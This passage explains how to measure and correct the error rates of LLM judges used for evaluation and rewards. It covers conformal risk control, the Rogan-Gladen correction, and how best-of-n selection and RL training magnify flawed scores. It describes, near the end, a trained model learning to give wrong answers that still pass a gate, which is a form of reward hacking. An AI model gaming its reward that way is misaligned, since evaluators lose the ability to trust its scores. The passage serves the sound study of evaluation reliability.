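Dev and colleagues released a free tool that does some of this work. One of its tests rewrites an answer so that the verdict should change but the topic and structure stay the same. People can then accept, edit or reject each rewrite. This review can be necessary, since in a test using records of AI agents' actions, people had to edit 14 of the 16 rewrites that were meant to break the rules.

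A small test can make a judge look more reliable than it is. A judge that rejects all 10 wrong answers in a test could still have a false acceptance rate as high as about 26%, whereas if it rejects all 100 in a larger test, the upper limit is about 3%. Invented errors may also differ from the ones systems really make, so people should label a sample of each system's real answers too.

Pang and colleagues use labelled answers to set a gate's cut-off. Their approach builds on conformal risk control, a statistical method that keeps the expected share of answers that are both wrong and accepted below a chosen limit. In its basic form, the number of wrong answers accepted, plus one, can't exceed the limit times one more than the number of labelled answers. With 200 labelled answers and a 5% limit, the gate may accept at most nine wrong ones.

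That limit is a percentage of all answers, not just the wrong ones. If 20% of answers are wrong, a 5% limit allows 25% of those wrong answers to be accepted. The guarantee also assumes that new answers resemble the labelled ones.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once evaluators know both acceptance rates, they can estimate how many answers are really right. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the relationship for failed answers, but the algebra is the same for right ones. The answers that pass are a mixture of right ones and wrong ones:

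observed pass rate = true acceptance rate × share right + false acceptance rate × share wrong

Solving for the share that is right gives:

share right = (observed pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers pass, the true acceptance rate is 95% and the false acceptance rate is 20%. The estimated share of right answers is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 53.3%. At those rates, about 507 of the about 533 right answers and 93 of the 467 wrong answers would pass, which adds up to 600.

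This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Shen and colleagues warn that it is unreliable with few human labels. If the 20% came from 10 of 50 wrong answers, the true false acceptance rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, and the corrected share would fall from 58% to 44% across that range. Shen and colleagues propose estimating all three quantities together while keeping the judge's error rates within ranges that the labelled data support.

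A correction can also make a comparison worse if it uses one false acceptance rate for systems that make different mistakes. In the earlier LoCoMo example, a system that is right half the time has a pass rate of about 81% if its errors are vague and 56% if they are specific. Correcting both figures with a false acceptance rate of 37%, the average for the two kinds of error, gives 71% and 29%. This widens the gap between two equally good systems from about 26 points to 41, so each system needs its own labelled sample to estimate its false acceptance rate.

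### Why the flaw grows in training and selection

A flawed score does more harm when developers use it to choose answers, because choosing the highest score favours answers that the score overrates. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong but outscore every right answer. If the system answers each question once, it gives one of these wrong answers 5% of the time. If it makes 16 independent attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one, that rises to 56% (1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>). Real attempts often repeat the same mistake, so the increase would usually be smaller.

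Chang and Yasin chose the steered answers partly by word overlap, which may be part of the reason their composite accepted more of the wrong answers from segmented steering than from the unadjusted model.

Training can magnify small errors in a score. In the methods that Wan and colleagues used, a model writes a group of answers to each question. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group consisted of the two treaty answers, scored by the plain average, their rewards of 0.629 and 0.625 would become +1 for the wrong answer and −1 for the right one. Training would push the model towards the wrong answer as strongly as if the scores had been 1 and 0.

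Word overlap isn't always a bad reward, however. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained a model to search for information using three different rewards. They then measured how often its answers contained the reference, averaged over three benchmarks:

| Reward | Answers containing the reference |
|---|---|
| F1 | 60.6% |
| Whether the answer contains the reference | 59.5% |
| Exact match | 39.7% |

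The second reward often led to long answers with irrelevant information, as recall did in *MaskSearch*. F1 did slightly better, but the model had to put a short final answer between tags, which favored F1. F1 also ranged from 0 to 1, while the other two rewards were either −1 or 1. Song and colleagues compared the three models only on word matching, so the results don't show which reward produced the most right answers.

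Averaging rubric ratings causes a related problem. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, point out that models learn easy criteria such as fluency early in training. An average can then rank a polished answer above one that meets the decisive requirement. They compared several ways of turning rubric ratings into a reward, including a gate (which they call a veto) and the minimum. The figures are averages over six benchmarks:

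| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal-weight average | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Focal Reward | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

The veto and the minimum both did worse than the plain average. One possible reason is that a gate often gives every answer in a group the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. But most of the benchmarks covered open-ended tasks such as writing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with definite answers, the veto was only 0.3 to 1.1 points behind the average.

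Focal Reward keeps the average but moves weight towards criteria that the model's better answers don't yet satisfy. With Huang and colleagues' settings, a criterion that is 50% satisfied gets about 25 times the weight of one that is 90% satisfied. This reweighting might help a model learn, but a wrong answer can still earn credit for other qualities.

A gate can work as a reward for factual questions. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 if a judge found the answer equivalent to the reference, and 0 otherwise. Their model's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 18.9% to 28.3%. A standard training algorithm, apparently with the same reward, reached 23.6%, so about half of the gain came from their new training method.

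Even a good gate needs checking again during training, because the model may learn to give wrong answers that pass. Suppose training raises the pass rate in the earlier example from 60% to 75%, while the true acceptance rate stays at 95%. Using the old false acceptance rate of 20%, the corrected share of right answers rises from 53% to 73%. But if the false acceptance rate has risen to 50%, the real share is only 56%.
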